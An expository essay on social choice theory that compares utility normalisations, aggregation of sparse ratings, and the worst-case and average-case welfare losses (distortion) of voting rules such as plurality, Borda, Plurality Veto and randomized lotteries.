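Marchant, in *Utilitarianism without individual utilities*, identifies a condition that separates unit range from alternative normalisations. If there are two voters and each one's favourite is the other's last choice, the rule must select both of these options or neither. Let one voter value A, C and B at 1, 0.6 and 0, and let the other value B, C and A at 1, 0.1 and 0. Unit range ties A and B, with C behind. Unit sum selects B, by 0.91 to 0.63, and variance normalisation selects A, by 2.43 to 2.22. The condition is attractive if we think that two people with directly opposed first and last choices should cancel out, but less so if we think that their attitudes to the remaining options should also affect how much influence they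 have.

### The case for equal variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord take the second view. They focus mainly on a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct and has to weigh the theories against each other, but they apply the same methods to comparisons between people. They aim to give everyone "equal say", meaning equal influence over the decision.

One objection to unit sum is that it treats voters with mirror-image preferences differently. A voter who values three options at 1, 0.9 and 0 dislikes one option about as much as a voter who values them at 1, 0.1 and 0 likes one. Unit sum gives the first voter's favourite only 0.53 and the second voter's favourite 0.91, so it penalises voters for liking more of the options. Unit range and variance normalisation give both voters the same influence.

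They object that unit range depends only on a theory's best and worst outcomes. They imagine Sophie, who is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1 per cent to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Unit range makes a single lie as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony under the first, so Sophie must not lie to a murderer even to save her family.

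Voters can differ in the same way. Suppose there are ten options. One voter values five of them at 1 and five at 0. Another values one at 1, one at 0, four at 0.45 and four at 0.55. In a choice among the eight options that the second voter places near the middle, unit range can give the first voter ten times as much influence as the second. Variance normalisation reduces this to about 4.6 times, because the second voter's utilities are less spread out and so are divided by a smaller number.

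Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also offer two formal arguments. One treats a person's utilities as a point in space, with one axis for each option. People who are indifferent among all the options lie on a diagonal line and have no influence, so distance from that line can serve as a measure of influence. With unit range, an A-first voter from the disagreement example is at (1, 0.6, 0). The nearest point on the line has 0.533 for every option, and the distance is

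√(0.467² + 0.067² + 0.533²) ≈ 0.71.

The third voter's distance is 0.78, so scaling to unit range gives that voter more influence by this measure. Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equalising the distances also equalises the variances.

But distance can also mean the largest difference on any single axis, and equal say then gives unit range again. If distance means the sum of the differences on all the axes, equal say gives another normalisation, based on the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that straight-line distance is not obviously the right choice.

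Their other argument is about voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how the rest of the population will vote, and we give one person slightly more weight. Variance normalisation is the only method that makes the expected gain, measured in that person's own normalised utilities, the same whoever gets the extra weight. If we count only the chance of changing the result, and not how much the change matters to the person, the argument instead supports equalising the average difference between pairs of options. The three philosophers tentatively favour variance normalisation because it is the only method that both arguments can support.

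### Faint preferences and extra options

All these methods can give a person with almost nothing at stake as much influence as someone with a great deal at stake. Suppose three tenants vote between two paints for a shared hallway. Two slightly prefer the colour of one paint, and the third is severely allergic to it. With only two options, every normalisation in the table scales each tenant's preference to the same size, however slight it is, so the allergic tenant loses by two to one. If the other two had no preference, they would have no influence and the allergic tenant would win.

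Another objection is that a new option can change everyone's scale. For example, we can add an option D to the utilities that made C the unit-range winner by 2.1 to 2. The two A-first voters value D at 0.1. The third voter values D twice as much as B, so we have to halve that voter's other utilities to keep their favourite at 1.

| Option | Each A-first voter | Third voter before D | Third voter after D | Total before D | Total after D |
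|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | **2** |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.45 | **2.1** | 1.65 |
| D | 0.1 | – | 1 | – | 1.2 |

The winner changes from C to A, although D does not win and nobody has changed their mind about the other three options. The winner also changes to A under variance normalisation, by 4.97 to 4.25. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that relative utilitarianism can reverse a ranking in this way and compare it with the Borda count, which has the same weakness.

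Normalising separately for every decision can produce cycles. If we compare options two at a time and rescale the utilities for each pair, every voter gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, so the method is the same as pairwise majority.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to normalise once, over all the decisions a person might face. The two tenants' views about paint would then be tiny compared with their views about their health or their jobs, while the third tenant's allergy would remain important. Adding D to a particular ballot would also change nothing, since the wider set would already include it. But we would have to know roughly how each option compares with everything else that might happen to a person, and how likely each possibility is. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that this is much harder to apply, but they are trying to say which choice is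 correct, not to design a practical procedure.

### Raters who score different options

Each user of an online platform scores only a few of its videos, products or papers. Normalising each person's scores separately can then fail even if everyone agrees. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four options whose true values are −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the raters score the first three, and the other half the last three. Both groups report the true values, but on different scales.

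| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| First group's scores | −3 | −2 | 0 | – |
| Second group's scores | – | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| First group with unit range | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | – |
| Second group with unit range | – | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Average of the unit-range scores | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Scores after joint scaling | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 4/3 |

The true gaps between neighbouring options are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1, but the gaps between the averages are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 1. Option 2 is the worst option the second group saw, so unit range gives it 0 even though option 1 is worse.

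Joint scaling uses the options that both groups scored. After unit-range normalisation, both groups have a gap of 2/3 between options 2 and 3, so their units already match. The second group's scores are 1/3 lower on both options, so we add 1/3 to all of that group's scores. The two groups' scores for options 2 and 3 are then equal, and the gaps have the correct ratio.

Normalising each rater's scores separately can also lose the order of the options. Suppose options numbered 1 to 100 have true values equal to their numbers, and every rater scores options 1 and 2 and one other. The third option is always the best that the rater has seen, so unit range gives it 1, whether it is option 3 or option 100. Ninety-eight options tie for first place, and more raters of the same kind would not separate them. Allouah and colleagues use this pattern to prove that no method of normalising each rater separately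 can always recover preferences that everyone shares, given mild conditions on the method and on how we combine the scores.

Their own algorithm, Mehestan, starts with unit range and then adjusts each rater's unit and zero by comparing the rater with others who scored some of the same options. In simulations with 150 raters and 300 options, Mehestan recovered the true values well once raters had scored enough options, while taking the median of unit-range scores did not. When the scores were very sparse, the median did better because too few raters had scored the same options.

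Joint scaling also allows dishonest raters to distort other people's scales. Mehestan therefore limits how far any one rater can move an option's final score. A stricter limit protects more, but each option then needs more raters before the algorithm is guaranteed to recover shared preferences.

That guarantee applies to people who agree about everything except the scale. If two raters really have different amounts at stake, matching the gaps between the options they both rated removes that difference, just as unit-range normalisation does.

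### A fact, a fairness rule or a convenience

Someone who normalises utilities may be claiming as a fact that everyone's best and worst outcomes are equally far apart, or that everyone's utilities have the same variance. The example with D shows that this claim cannot be right for utilities normalised afresh on each ballot, because adding a name to the ballot does not halve the third voter's real gain from getting C instead of A. This objection does not apply to a claim about everything that could happen in people's lives, but Hausman's point about modest and extravagant wishes still counts against such a claim. *Comparing Utilities*, an essay by Abram Demski shared by Habryka (2020), explains to AI alignment researchers that different agents' utilities are not directly comparable, a point Demski had heard people misunderstand.

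Normalisation is easier to defend as a fairness rule. We might believe that one person feels everything far more intensely than others and still refuse to let that person decide every question. Karni and Weymark treat people as if they had equal capacities for well-being even if they do not, and cite Robbins in support. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) likewise places relative utilitarianism among the rules that reject comparisons of utility and rely on procedural criteria. On this reading, the tenants' vote may be fair, but the normalised total does not measure how much good the paint does. A planner who adopts the rule is no longer seeking the greatest total utility, and with three or more options the rankings do not identify the outcome with the greatest normalised total either.

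Researchers also normalise utilities to make problems manageable. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) lists the usual reasons for normalising. It removes the effect of arbitrary units and gives each voter something like one vote to spread over the options. It also stops people from gaining influence by multiplying all their numbers, though they can still exaggerate within the scale. Finally, it makes it possible to find useful worst-case bounds on lost welfare, which there is little hope of doing when utilities have no limit. Aziz calls this last reason somewhat "self-serving".

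Aziz adds a justification that does not require comparisons between people. If a rule always achieves at least half of the greatest possible normalised total, no other option can give every person more than twice as much utility as the chosen one, because its total would also be more than twice as large. This remains true if we multiply anyone's utilities by a positive number, since the guarantee compares each person's utilities only with that person's own. It therefore holds for people's real utilities even if the normalised ones are fictional. However, it requires a meaningful zero for each person, because adding a constant changes what counts as twice as much. The guarantee is also weak, since A always satisfies it in the three-voter election even though A is the third voter's worst outcome.

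## How much welfare rankings can lose in the worst case

A rule that always achieves at least half of the greatest possible total never loses more than a factor of 2. In 2006 the computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed comparing voting rules by the largest factor that each can lose, and named it distortion. They were thinking of software agents, which can often calculate an exact utility for every option but pass on only the order when they vote. For a rule f,

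distortion(f) = the largest possible value of W(x*) / W(f),

where W(x*) is the total utility of the utilitarian optimum and W(f) is the total utility of the option that f selects. We look for the largest value over every number of voters, every set of ballots and every permitted utility profile that fits the ballots. If f chooses by lottery, W(f) is its expected total. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds the optimum, and a distortion of 3 means that it always achieves at least a third of the greatest total.

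### Two options, with and without normalisation

Anshelevich and colleagues describe a tied election in which half of n voters prefer a and half prefer b. Selecting a could yield only about a third of the total utility that b would. The loss cannot be any larger if each voter's utilities add up to 1, because every supporter of a then values it at 1/2 or more. This gives a a total of at least n/4, leaving at most 3n/4 for b.

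Majority rule never does worse than this, because a majority winner has at least n/2 supporters. No other deterministic rule (one that doesn't use lotteries) can do better, since it has to pick one side of the tie. A coin toss achieves a total utility of n/2 on average, so in a tie it loses at most a factor of 1.5.

If utilities have no upper limit, the loss in a tie is also unlimited, and lotteries help only a little. Boutilier and colleagues consider ballots on which each of m options is somebody's favourite. Any lottery gives at least one option a probability of 1/m or less, and one voter may value that option so highly that all other utilities are negligible. The lottery then loses a factor of about m. Choosing uniformly at random never loses more than a factor of m, because it selects the best option with probability 1/m. Without normalisation, therefore, no rule has a better worst-case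 guarantee than choosing uniformly at random, which ignores the ballots.

Most researchers therefore use the looser version of unit sum, in which each voter's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1. The bounds below measure losses in this normalised total, so the doubts about whether it measures real welfare apply to them too.

### Why plurality has the best deterministic guarantee

Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010), in *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication*, give a short proof that plurality never loses more than a factor of m²:

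1. The m options share n first places, so the plurality winner has at least n/m of them.
2. Each of these voters divides a utility of 1 among m options, so their favourite gets at least 1/m.
3. The winner's total is therefore at least n/m × 1/m = n/m².
4. Nobody values any option above 1, so no total exceeds n.

With ten options, the loss is at most a factor of 100. *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting* (Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) proved that every deterministic rule has a distortion that grows at least in proportion to m², where m is the number of options.

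An example from Anshelevich and colleagues' survey shows why. Suppose 80 voters rank ten options. Options 1 to 8 get ten first places each, and options 9 and 10 get none. The 40 voters who rank one of options 1 to 4 first all put option 9 second, and the other 40 put option 10 second.

- If the rule selects option 9 or 10, the voters may care only about their favourites. The selected option then has a total of 0, while options 1 to 8 have 10 each.
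- If the rule selects option 1, its ten supporters may value all ten options equally, at 1/10 each, and the supporters of options 2 to 4 may care only about their favourites. Option 1 then has a total of 1. The other 40 voters may divide their utility equally between their favourite and option 10, whose total is then 40 × 1/2 + 10 × 1/10 = 21.

The same reasoning applies to options 2 to 8, so whichever option a deterministic rule picks from these ballots, another option can have at least 21 times its total utility. With m options, this factor is m(m − 2)/4 + 1.

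Caragiannis and Procaccia also studied software agents that vote for each option with a probability equal to its utility. Plurality's distortion then approaches 1 as the number of agents grows, so the loss does not come from each ballot naming only one option.

### Why Borda's distortion is unbounded

Caragiannis and colleagues found an exact formula for the most that a given choice can lose on given ballots. Suppose the rule selects x, which p voters rank first. For any other option y, add up 1/(y's position) over all the voters who rank y above x, and call the largest such sum s. The worst-case loss is

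1 + m × s / p.

The formula comes from choosing the utilities that make x look as bad as the ballots allow. Voters who rank x first value all options equally, so x gets only 1/m from each of them. Voters who rank y above x divide their utility equally among y and the options they rank above y, and give x nothing. The remaining voters assign all their utility to their first choice.

Applied to the three-voter election, in which two voters ranked A above C above B and one ranked B above C above A, the formula gives:

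| Option selected | First places (p) | Largest sum (s) | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | Unbounded |

The choice of A can lose a factor of 2.5 if the two A-first voters are indifferent and the third cares only about B. C has no first places, so its total could be zero. Any rule that sometimes selects an option nobody ranks first therefore has unbounded distortion, and the Borda count is such a rule. Consider these three ballots:

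| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | B | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | D | C | A | B |

C wins the Borda count with 6 points, against 4 for each of the others. It also beats every rival by two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner. Copeland's rule selects C too, because it wins the most head-to-head contests. If the voters care only about their favourites, C's total utility is 0. But if they value their second choice as much as their first, C's total is 1.5 and the others have 0.5 each. A rule that minimises distortion never selects C here, even though C's total utility could be three times that of any other option.

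### What lotteries gain

Choosing the winner by lottery can spread the risk of a poor outcome. In the three-voter election, the best lottery selects A with probability 8/15, B with probability 5/15 and C with probability 2/15. Its worst cases are the three utility profiles below, and in each its expected total utility falls short of the maximum by the same factor.

| Utilities | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Expected total | Loss |
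|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-first voters care only about A, the other is indifferent | **7/3** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7/5 | 5/3 |
| A-first voters are indifferent, the other cares only about B | 2/3 | **5/3** | 2/3 | 1 | 5/3 |
| Everyone values their top two options equally and their last at 0 | 1 | 1/2 | **3/2** | 9/10 | 5/3 |

The worst-case loss falls from 2.5 to about 1.67. Boutilier and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently find the best lottery for any set of ballots by solving a linear program.

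They also prove that no lottery can keep the loss below about √m/3 on all ballots. Suppose there are 100 options and 1,000 voters, in ten groups of 100 with a different favourite each. A lottery has to give one of these favourites a probability of 1/10 or less. That option's supporters may care about nothing else, while the other 900 voters value all 100 options equally. The neglected favourite then has a total of 100 + 9 = 109, and every other option has 9. The lottery's expected total is at most

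1/10 × 109 + 9/10 × 9 = 19,

so it loses a factor of at least 5.7. On comparable ballots with 100 options, a deterministic rule can lose a factor of more than 2,400.

Boutilier and colleagues' harmonic lottery comes close to this limit. It gives an option 1 point for each voter who ranks it first, 1/2 for each who ranks it second, 1/3 for each who ranks it third, and so on. Half the time, the lottery picks an option with probability proportional to its points, and the other half it picks uniformly at random from all m options.

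An option's total utility never exceeds its points. A voter's k-th choice is worth at most 1/k to them, because the k − 1 options above it are worth at least as much and each voter's utilities sum to 1. If the optimum has many points, the first half of the procedure has a good chance of selecting it. If it has few points, its total utility is also low, and a uniform choice, which achieves n/m on average, is not much worse. Setting the boundary between the two cases at n√((ln m + 1)/m) points gives a maximum loss of 2√(m(ln m + 1)).

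Ebadian and colleagues removed the logarithm with a rule that uses a random shortlist of √m options. They draw the shortlist from a distribution under which, for every option y, the expected number of voters who prefer y to everything on the shortlist is at most n/√m. Such a distribution always exists. The rule then tosses a coin to decide whether to pick uniformly at random from the shortlist or from all the options.

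To see why this works, let S be the expected combined total utility of the shortlisted options. Most voters like something on the shortlist at least as much as the optimum, and the exceptions number at most n/√m on average and value the optimum at no more than 1 each. The optimum's total is therefore at most S + n/√m. The rule's expected total is at least

1/2 × (S/√m + n/m) = (S + n/√m) / (2√m),

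so it loses a factor of at most 2√m. The same proof works if each voter's utilities run from 0 to 1 instead of adding up to 1.

| Rule | Guaranteed maximum loss | 16 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | m² | 256 | 10,000 |
| Uniform choice | m | 16 | 100 |
| Harmonic lottery | 2√(m(ln m + 1)) | 15.5 | 47 |
| Random shortlist | 2√m | 8 | 20 |

Few organisations would accept these lotteries for an important decision. In the three-voter election, the harmonic lottery gives A a 38 per cent chance, B 32 per cent and C 30 per cent, so it barely differs from a uniform choice. It can also select an option that every voter ranks last.

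### When disutility is distance

The guarantees improve greatly if we assume more about where utilities come from. Suppose voters and options are points in a shared space, such as homes and possible sites for a library, or positions on a political spectrum. The distance between a voter and an option measures how bad the option is for that voter, so voters rank nearer options higher. These distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Distortion is now the total distance from the voters to the selected option, divided by the smallest such total for any option.

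A tie again shows that no deterministic rule can guarantee a loss below 3. Put a at 0 and b at 1 on a line. Half of the n voters live at b, and the other half live at the midpoint and lean slightly towards a. The total distance to b is n/2 × 1/2 = n/4, and the total distance to a is n/2 × 1/2 + n/2 × 1 = 3n/4. A rule that breaks the tie in favour of a therefore loses a factor of 3. If the rule favours b, swapping the roles of a and b gives the same loss.

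With two options, the majority winner also never loses more than a factor of 3. Suppose at least half the voters prefer a to b, and let D be the distance between a and b.

1. Each voter who prefers a is at least D/2 from b. Otherwise, travelling from a to b through that voter would be shorter than D.
2. The total cost of b is therefore at least n/2 × D/2 = nD/4.
3. Replacing b with a raises nobody's cost by more than D, and raises it only for the voters who prefer b. The total rises by at most nD/2, which is at most twice the cost of b.

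The cost of a is therefore at most three times the cost of b. A Condorcet winner wins every such comparison, so its cost is at most three times the lowest cost of any alternative, as *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) notes.

This proof needs no normalisation, because every voter's cost is a distance measured in the same unit. The same D limits how much any voter can lose in step 3 and sets the minimum cost in step 1. If we multiplied only one voter's distances by a large enough number, the triangle inequality would fail, unless that voter was equally far from everything. We can only rescale everyone's distances together, which leaves the ratio of total costs unchanged.

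However, using a common unit assumes that an extra 100 metres is no greater a burden for a disabled person than for anyone else. Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*, give other reasons why the model may fail. The burden of a journey may grow faster than its length, people may prefer a site because it is on their way to work, and voters may choose a politician they trust over one who is closer to their views.

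Two options can also have nearly equal total costs when one has several times the total utility of the other. Suppose 100 voters have utilities between 0 and 1, and each voter's cost is 1 minus their utility. If two options have total utilities of 3 and 1, their total costs are 97 and 99. Choosing the worse option raises the total cost by about 2 per cent but loses two thirds of the achievable utility.

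With more than two options, there may be no Condorcet winner, and researchers took several years to find a rule that always achieves a distortion of 3. Anshelevich and colleagues recount that Copeland's rule has a distortion of 5, a 2019 rule achieved about 4.24, and Plurality Matching reached 3 in 2020. A simpler successor, Plurality Veto, is easy to run by hand. Each voter puts a token on their favourite option. The voters then take turns removing one token from the option they like least among those that still have tokens. When only one token is left, the option holding it wins.

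The best possible lottery is still unknown, but the best guarantee is now within 0.03 of the known lower bound. In the tied example, any lottery must give one of the options a probability of 1/2 or less, and if that option is the better one, the expected cost is at least twice the minimum. Some researchers conjectured that 2 was achievable, but *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (2026) recounts how others disproved this with a lower bound that approaches about 2.1126 as the number of options grows. In 2024, the first lottery to stay below 3 for any number of voters and options guaranteed about 2.753. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) gives 2.1248 as the latest guarantee, while *Distortion in Online Voting* (November 2026) lists 2.13713.

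These guarantees depend on using complete rankings. A lottery that uses only the share of voters who prefer each option to each other option cannot guarantee less than 3, and one that uses only the winner of each head-to-head contest cannot guarantee less than 4. Breaking rankings into pairwise comparisons without recording which voter made each one therefore discards useful information, even though none of it concerns strength of preference.

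### Utilities that depend on known features

Bounds that grow with the number of options mean little when the options are all the answers a chatbot could give. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, replace the number of options with the number of features, d. Each option has a non-negative score on every feature, each voter puts a non-negative weight on every feature, and both lists add up to 1. The voter's utility is the sum of each weight multiplied by the matching score. If a voter weights accuracy, brevity and friendliness at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an answer that scores 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 is worth

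0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.32.

Ge and colleagues also assume that the options are varied enough for every voter's list of weights to be a weighted average of the options' lists of scores. Their deterministic rule shortlists the highest-scoring option on each feature and holds a plurality vote on the shortlist. The proof that it loses at most a factor of d³ resembles the one for plurality:

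1. Each voter gives some feature a weight of at least 1/d.
2. The voter's weights are an average of the options' scores, so the shortlisted option for that feature scores at least 1/d on it. The voter therefore values that option at 1/d² or more.
3. The winner has at least n/d votes from a shortlist of at most d options, so its total is at least n/d³. No total exceeds n.

With lotteries, the loss grows in proportion to √d if the rule has access to the features, and at most in proportion to d if it doesn't. Under ordinary plurality, the loss inevitably depends on the number of options or voters. Under the harmonic lottery, the loss cannot be bounded in terms of d alone.

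Feature scores also prevent duplicates from changing an answer's value. Under unit sum, a voter who values one answer at 1 and the rest at 0 must value it at 1/2 if an identical copy is added to the list. In the linear model, the original keeps its value, and the copy gets the same value because it has the same features.

The practical value of Ge and colleagues' approach depends on d. Language models often represent a text with a thousand or more numbers. For d = 1,000, the deterministic guarantee limits the loss to at most a factor of a billion, while √d is about 32. The approach is therefore most promising when a few features explain most of what people care about. Like unit sum, it also gives every voter equal influence by assumption.

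### Rules for a planner who is unsure which assumption holds

A planner may not know whether utilities behave like distances, and Gkatzelis and colleagues show that the best rules under either assumption do badly under the other. Plurality Veto can select an option that hardly any voters rank first, which yields very little total utility if voters care only about their favourites. The harmonic lottery can select an option that everyone ranks last, and if utilities do behave like distances, that option may be arbitrarily far from the voters.

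One solution for deterministic rules is to remove the options with very few first places and then run Plurality Veto. If the cut-off is a third of the average number of first places, n/(3m), every remaining option has enough support for the plurality proof to work, and the maximum loss is 3m². When costs are distances, removing the unpopular options raises the maximum loss from 3 to 12. A lower cut-off brings the 12 closer to 9 but raises the 3m² bound.

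For lotteries, the rule starts from the Plurality Veto winner and picks a random voter. It usually selects that winner, but with a small probability it selects an option that this voter ranks above the winner, favouring options near the top of the ballot. In the table, ε is a small positive number that the planner chooses, and "order m²" means the loss grows in proportion to m².

| Rule | Distortion if utilities add up to 1 | Distortion if costs are distances |
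|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Order m² | 2m − 1 |
| Copeland | Unbounded | 5 |
| Plurality Veto | Grows with the number of voters | 3 |
| Plurality Veto after removing unpopular options | Order m² | 9 + ε |
| A random voter's favourite | Order m√m | Just below 3 |
| Harmonic lottery | Order √(m log m) | Unbounded |
| Plurality Veto combined with a harmonic lottery | At most order √m × log m | 3 + ε |

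Gkatzelis and colleagues prove that some sacrifice is unavoidable. Any deterministic rule with a distortion of exactly 3 for distances has a distortion of at least order m²√m when utilities add up to 1.

### Does worst-case analysis reward the wrong rules?

Alipour and Goyal (2026) observe in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that when each voter's utilities add up to 1, plurality has the best possible guarantee of any deterministic rule, while Borda and Copeland have none. This is counterintuitive because many voting theorists consider plurality one of the worst rules in common use. Plurality ignores how voters rank candidates below first place, and a minor candidate can change the winner by taking votes from a similar one. Alipour and Goyal think such findings have limited distortion's influence on the design of real voting systems.

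Defenders of distortion can reply that the unit-sum assumption is to blame, not the idea of measuring lost welfare. When costs are distances, Copeland's total cost is at most 5 times the lowest possible, while plurality's can be 2m − 1 times the lowest possible with m options. But this reply doesn't help Borda, which *On the Distortion of Voting with Multiple Representative Candidates* (2017) lists with plurality among the rules whose losses have no constant limit even when costs are distances. Alipour and Goyal offer a defence of both Borda and Copeland. If voters' rankings are partly random, the two rules have guarantees that do not depend on the number of options, and plurality does much worse.

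Another reply is to measure the loss by subtraction. A ratio becomes enormous whenever the selected option's total is close to zero, even if the best alternative is only slightly better. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore also study regret, the largest possible difference between the two totals, divided by the number of voters. In the notation of their formula, it is s/n. On the three ballots that put C second every time, the two measures disagree:

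| Option selected | Worst-case ratio | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| A, B or D | 6.33 | 0.44 |
| C | Unbounded | **0.33** |

A planner who wants to minimise regret selects C, as Borda and Copeland do. Caragiannis and colleagues also compared rules on simulated and real ballots. The regret-minimising rule did better on average than every other rule they tried, even when they measured performance by distortion. They used this rule in RoboVote, a website that helps groups make decisions.

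The distortion-minimising rule lost that comparison because it protects against utility profiles that may rarely occur. Its choice of A in the three-voter election loses a factor of 2.5 only if both voters who rank A first are indifferent and the third cares only about B. Boutilier and colleagues call their worst-case model "certainly the least practical" of the three they study, and the other two use information about how utilities are distributed. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues, 2023) likewise replaces the worst case with an expected loss. A worst-case guarantee remains useful to a planner who has no information about the distribution of utilities, or has reason to distrust it.

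## When rankings are good enough on average

A planner who knows the distribution of voters' utilities can use the ballots to choose the option with the greatest expected total utility, rather than guard against the worst case. Boutilier and colleagues study this approach under three assumptions: every voter's utilities come from the same known distribution, different voters' utilities are independent, and the distribution treats all options alike, so swapping two options' names would not change it.

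### Scoring each rank by its expected utility

Under these assumptions, the best rule awards points by position, and the points for a position are the expected utility of an option ranked there:

1. An option's expected total is the sum of the voters' expected utilities for it.
2. Because voters are independent, only a voter's own ballot tells us anything about that voter's utilities.
3. Because the distribution treats options alike, a voter's highest utility is equally likely to belong to any option. The ballot reveals which option it belongs to, but not how high it is.
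4. A voter's expected utility for an option therefore depends only on the option's rank. If each voter gives their k-th choice the expected value of their k-th highest utility, an option's points equal its expected total.

No other rule that sees only the ballots has a greater expected total.

Suppose utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A voter's three utilities divide this interval into four gaps, each with an expected length of 1/4. To see why, imagine four random points on a circle of circumference 1. By symmetry, the four arcs between them have the same expected length. Cutting the circle at one of the points and straightening it gives an interval with three random points on it. The expected utilities of a voter's first, second and third choices are therefore 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

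In the three-voter election, two voters rank A above C above B, and one ranks B above C above A. The expected totals are

- A: 3/4 + 3/4 + 1/4 = 7/4
- B: 1/4 + 1/4 + 3/4 = 5/4
- C: 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/2

and A is the best choice. The points fall by 1/4 at each step down the ballot, so they always produce the same winner as Borda's 2, 1 and 0. With m options, the k-th choice has an expected utility of (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1). The steps are again equal, so the Borda count is the best rule for any number of options.

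A is only the best bet. If we drew utilities for these ballots many times, C's total would exceed A's about 23 per cent of the time, and B's would exceed A's about 10 per cent of the time.

A different distribution can change the winner. Suppose each option is independently worth 1 to a voter with probability p and 0 otherwise, and voters rank equally good options in random order.

| Distribution | Expected utility of first, second and third choices | A | B | C |
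|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | **1.75** | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Few good options (p = 0.1) | 0.271, 0.028, 0.001 | **0.543** | 0.273 | 0.084 |
| Mostly good options (p = 0.9) | 0.999, 0.972, 0.729 | 2.727 | 2.457 | **2.916** |

C has the greatest expected total whenever p is above 2/3. The ballots don't record strength of preference, so it now comes from the planner's assumption about the distribution. A second choice is expected to lie a tenth of the way from the last choice to the first when p is 0.1, as in the low-C profile, and nine tenths of the way when p is 0.9, as in the high-C profile.

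### Testing rules on simulated voters

Boutilier and colleagues ran the Borda count on simulated elections with 3 to 20 options, 50 or 100 voters and uniformly distributed utilities. They generated 1,000 elections of each size. The greatest total utility exceeded the Borda winner's by much less than 1 per cent on average, and never by more than 10 per cent.

They also used ratings of jokes that real people had given on a scale from −10 to 10. They took the eight most-rated jokes and treated the ratings as utilities. From 100 sample electorates of 100 people each, a computer found the best points for each position:

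0.25, 0.15, 0.14, 0.13, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10, 0.

The six middle places get nearly equal points, while the points for first and last place differ clearly from the rest. On 406 other electorates, these learned points and the Borda count each lost less than 0.9 per cent on average. The Borda count did slightly better because the learned points fitted the samples too closely. Giving one point to each of a voter's top three jokes lost 1.13 per cent on average and about 15 per cent at worst.

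However, percentages like these make any rule look good. With 100 voters, ten options and utilities drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, every option's total is close to 50, and the greatest is usually about 54. Picking an option at random would therefore lose only about 8 per cent of the greatest total on average.

Social utility efficiency corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over a random choice a rule achieves:

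efficiency = (expected total of the winner − expected total of a random option) / (expected greatest total − expected total of a random option).

A rule that always finds the optimum has an efficiency of 100 per cent, and a random choice has an efficiency of 0. Weber (1978) called this measure "effectiveness" in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*. For a large electorate with uniform utilities and m candidates, the Borda count's efficiency is √(m/(m + 1)) and plurality's is √(3m)/(m + 1).

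| Number of options | Borda | Plurality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 82% |
| 3 | 87% | 75% |
| 10 | 95% | 50% |
| 20 | 98% | 37% |

With two options, both rules are the same as majority rule, which loses 18 per cent of the possible improvement because a ballot does not show how much the voter cares. With more options, a full ranking reveals more about the differences in utility between them, since an option ranked far below the favourite is probably much worse. Weber concluded that with many candidates the Borda count is essentially as effective as any voting system can be.

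Robert Bordley extended such comparisons to other distributions with computer simulations in 1983. In *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, Merrill (1984) placed voters and candidates in a simulated political space and varied their numbers, their spread and the number of dimensions. The Borda count, Black's method and Coombs's method performed well, while plurality performed badly. Black's method elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses the Borda count. Coombs's method repeatedly eliminates the candidate ranked last by the most voters. In 2025 Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit compared 36 voting methods in a much larger spatial simulation, and again Borda and Condorcet methods did best and plurality did significantly worse.

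### Why large electorates help

If thirty voters cast the three original ballots in the same proportions, the chance that C has a greater total utility than A falls from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent. Voters who care unusually little about the difference tend to balance those who care unusually much. More ballots help here because the assumed distribution limits the utilities behind each ranking. They did not help in the invariance argument, where those utilities could be anything.

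Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, proves a result that holds for any rankings, in any proportions. It assumes that each voter's utilities are independent draws from a common distribution, arranged to fit that voter's ranking. Because the planner doesn't know each person's unit of utility, each voter's utilities are also multiplied by an unknown positive factor. These factors are independent, average 1 and have limited variance. As the population grows, the rule that scores each position in a ranking by its expected utility becomes almost certain to select an option whose average utility is within any chosen margin of the greatest.

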